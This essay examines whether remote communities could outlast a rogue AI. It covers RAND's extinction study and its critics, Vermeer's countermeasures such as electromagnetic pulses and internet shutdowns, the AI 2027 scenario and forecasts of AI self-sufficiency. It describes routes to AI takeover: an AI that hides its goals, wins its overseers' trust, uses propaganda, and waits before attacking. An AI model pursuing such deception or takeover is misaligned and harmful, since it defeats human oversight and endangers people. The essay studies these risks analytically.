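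### If the AI has unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main objection was that RAND should have started with how an AI might take power, rather than how it might kill everyone. The group argued that those who take power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Once an AI had control, the group said, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

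Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and was followed by the Dutch surrender. The example leaves out several days of fighting that the Dutch army had already lost, but it does show that a conqueror can take a country without killing most of its people. It is a poorer example of lasting control, because the occupiers depended on Dutch farmers and railway workers, and foreign armies drove them out five years later.

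The Observatory adds that an AI might use propaganda to weaken resistance, or steal money and hire people. It also gives RAND some credit for studying what AI could do rather than what it would want.

One reader of the reply wanted a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed, since even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The reader also thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the standard for judging RAND's work, because RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. But the reader suspected that RAND had overestimated how much robots would have to improve before an AI could use them in an attack.

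The reply to this comment was that a ruler who controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI would be in no hurry because it would have billions of years.

The reader was right that the two sides were answering different questions. RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone, and the Observatory asked how it could reach a position from which it could do so later. The second question is more useful for a remote community, because surviving the first attack would not make the community safe if another could come at any time in the next thousand years.

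But unlimited time helps an AI only if it can keep running. Suppose there is a chance *h* each year that the AI destroys a certain community, and a chance *f* that the AI itself fails for good. If both stay constant and small, and nothing else destroys the community, the chance that it outlasts the AI is about

*f* / (*f* + *h*).

If *h* is 1% and *f* is 3%, both invented figures, the community has a 75% chance of outlasting the AI. If the AI learns to make its own chips and *f* falls to 0.1%, the chance drops to about 9%. In the Observatory's version, *f* is practically zero, so even a small yearly danger eventually destroys the community. If that danger is 1% a year, a community has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

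The reply therefore refutes the idea that a self-sufficient AI would give up because its first attack missed some people. RAND's point about maintenance still holds, since an AI has to meet the maintenance requirement before it can benefit from waiting.

### Disabling the infrastructure on purpose

If an AI depends on electricity and networks, people might try to stop it by destroying them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) comes closest to studying this. Vermeer considers measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that might have a worldwide effect. He assumes an AI much harder to stop than today's systems, one that has spread across the world, threatens people on a large scale and can function without human maintainers.

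The most drastic measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding nuclear warheads in space, which could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks this would be worth considering only if the pulse did enough damage, there were enough suitable weapons, it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive, and other nuclear powers didn't strike back at what looked exactly like an attack.

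He doubts that all four would hold. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, so a data centre might protect its chips quite well. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering even a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Nobody could find out how much damage the explosions would do without setting them off.

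An electromagnetic pulse used against an AI would probably damage the electricity grid more than the chips, because long wires pick up more of the energy. The damage would hinder an AI that drew its power from the grid, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and food factories. If the AI had shielded robots, or could restart from backups, people would have badly damaged the equipment they needed to fight it. A farm with a few solar panels and short cables might fare better than a city, but so might an AI with its own panels.

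Vermeer also looks at shutting down the internet. Governments could disrupt the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect the largest exchanges and undersea cables. He thinks a capable AI might find other routes, and that nobody could cut every connection in time to matter. At best a shutdown would stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. People would still have to find and erase each copy, and organise this without the internet. Banks, emergency services and industrial controls would also lose their connections.

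The last option is to use other software against the AI. One kind of program would copy itself across the world's computers and take up processing time that the AI would otherwise use. Another would find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer finds these more promising but still highly speculative. A program independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself get out of control.

Vermeer concludes overall that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably, so governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. This counts against JWR's proposal to cut the grids and the internet, at least for an AI that no longer needs people. A blackout would do far more harm to an AI that still needed them, but people could then often do something less destructive, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Vermeer leaves that option outside his study but prefers it when people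 know where the targets are.

Governments might not know in time who was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played a committee advising the American president after rogue AI agents had launched a cyberattack around the world. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign country might retaliate and cause the collapse itself.

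RAND has since taken up the more hopeful idea that people could build safeguards that would hold against even a superintelligent AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, by writers who had disagreed with RAND about extinction, describes this as a revival of the hope of containing such a system. These safeguards would have to be in place before the AI escaped, so they are of little use to people planning for the aftermath.

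### The order of events in AI 2027

Scenario writers can go further than RAND and imagine a whole takeover. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. People keep control in one of its two endings.

In the other ending, a fictional American company trains an AI that appears loyal but has goals of its own. It designs a successor that serves those goals, and the successor wins the trust of the company and the government. An arms race between the US and China gives both countries a reason to let AI run more of their industry. They set up special economic zones where robots build factories that make more robots. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange what people take to be a peace treaty. The AI waits until 2030, when the robot economy can do without people, and then attacks with biological weapons. Drones kill the few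 survivors, including preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

Cotra cites the scenario as an example of an AI that gets people to provide the infrastructure it needs. There is no collapse before the attack, because the AI is using electricity and trade to build its replacement for human labour. If the argument about infrastructure dependence is right, a far-sighted AI would build this replacement first and attack afterwards, which is the worst order for remote communities. On the earlier estimate, watching all the world's land every day would wear out more than a million drones a year, but a robot economy of that size could replace them.

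The agreement between the story and the argument isn't evidence for either, because a scenario illustrates its assumptions without testing them. The robots in *AI 2027* arrive in time because its writers expected rapid progress in robotics, and the drones find everyone because the writers thought they would. Another writer could have the robots break down in their third winter, and neither story would show which version was right.

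Adding detail to a scenario also makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. Many other sequences may lead to the same outcome, so this is a reason to doubt the particular scenario more than the general danger.

A scenario is still useful for finding gaps, because its writer has to say where the electricity comes from, who repairs the robots and when people would notice. *AI 2027* addresses the electricity question, which the Natural News essay skips.

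### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and climate with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events a few months or years ahead. Over several months they gave probabilities, read each other's arguments and tried to change each other's minds. The approximate medians for AI by 2100 were as follows.

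| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.4% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 25% | 20% |

The two groups disagreed by a factor of six or more about the danger, but they agreed fairly closely that an AI catastrophe would probably leave more than 5,000 people alive. One reason the doubters gave was that an AI would have to reach remote and isolated populations as well as cities. Others answered that a sufficiently capable AI could do so if that were its goal.

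The shares in the last row are only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any forecaster's actual view. The catastrophe question also covers disasters that would hardly test whether remote communities survive a collapse, such as one that killed 11% of people and left most countries functioning. The share ending in extinction would presumably be higher among disasters bad enough to end trade and government everywhere.

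The 5,000-person threshold also doesn't match what the inhabitants of a remote village would want to know. Under the tournament's definition, humanity would be extinct if the only people left lived in 30 healthy villages of 150, but not if six million people were living in camps run by an AI.

The forecasts also date from just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and progress since then has been faster than most of the tournament's participants expected. The median superforecaster thought an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This gives some reason to think that low extinction forecasts based on slow progress were too low, though an error about mathematics doesn't show that they were.

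In late 2023, AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers depended partly on the wording. The survey also combined extinction with disempowerment, so its figures don't show how many respondents expected survivors.

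Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes this verdict on such numbers: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." That seems fair for the exact percentages. Vermeer was similarly sceptical of basing policy on forecasts, which is partly why his team looked for physical constraints instead.

Experts agree more about the present. Axios notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, gaining access to physical systems and resisting being turned off. But some of the behaviour that people fear has already appeared. The article says that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously without anyone directing them to.

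### When AI might manage without people

A forecast of when AI will become self-sufficient bears more directly on the comforting argument than a forecast of extinction does, because it gives a date after which the argument would fail. At the beginning of 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, or by early 2036.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Cotra describes how this might happen. In the early 2030s, AI would surpass the best human experts at any job a person can do remotely from a computer. It could then direct human workers to build robot bodies for it. Within a year or two, the robots might be running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials. She says she is very uncertain how hard the last part would be, but robotics seems to her to be progressing quickly, for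 much the same reasons that chatbots did.

Lee's median estimate for when AI will become self-sufficient is 50 years from now. He gives less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never will. He bases this mainly on reporting about machines that worked well but spread slowly. Ten years ago, Waymo's software already handled about 99% of driving situations correctly, but people found it very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Factories, repairs and official approval then took more time.

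Lee and Cotra seem to disagree mainly about how far away a capable prototype is. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. That isn't especially slow, since companies that started with 1,000 robots would have to double the number every 7 to 14 months to reach 100 million in that time. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore come before the prototype exists. If Cotra is right that robots mainly need better software, much of that wait may already be over.

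The two also draw on different periods of history. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that people who expect slow change tend to point to the last 150 years. Electricity, television and computers all arrived while the richest economies kept growing by about 2% a year, and each generation had enthusiasts who expected something more dramatic. People who expect fast change look back much further. In 3000 BC, growth may have been about 0.1% a year. At that rate an economy takes almost 700 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. They think growth could speed up again if AIs and robots could do all the work of making more AIs and robots.

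Each side can also explain why the other is mistaken. Those who expect slower growth think detailed stories about robots building robots always leave out the obstacles. Those who expect faster growth reply that the particular obstacles people name usually turn out to lower the peak growth rate without keeping it near 2%. This is partly why years of argument have changed few minds, and why observations over the next few years may be more useful.

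Cotra and Lee agree about some of the signs to look for in the next two or three years, but would interpret others differently.

| What people might see | Cotra's reading | Lee's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Production of humanoid robots rises rapidly | On track for her ten years | A sign that he is wrong, even if the robots are crude |
| Robots improve, but companies buy few humanoids | On track if machines still take over more of the chip and power industries | People will remain essential |
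| Software for general-purpose robots stops improving | The robot route will take longer | Agrees |
| Machines do 95% to 99% of most physical jobs | Progress, and worth tracking how many people are left | What he expects, with people still doing the rest |

The second and fourth rows matter most for this subject. An industry that is 99% automated would look almost self-sufficient on a graph, but it could stop within days if the remaining workers disappeared. Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people will still be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it won't be clear which of those jobs machines could take over. An AI might be just as unsure whether it still needed people.

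If a collapse came in 2040, AI would almost certainly not yet be self-sufficient according to Lee's figures, but probably would be according to Cotra's. Both forecasters assume that factories, laboratories and trade keep working in the meantime. A collapse in 2030 from some other cause would stop most of the progress either of them predicts.
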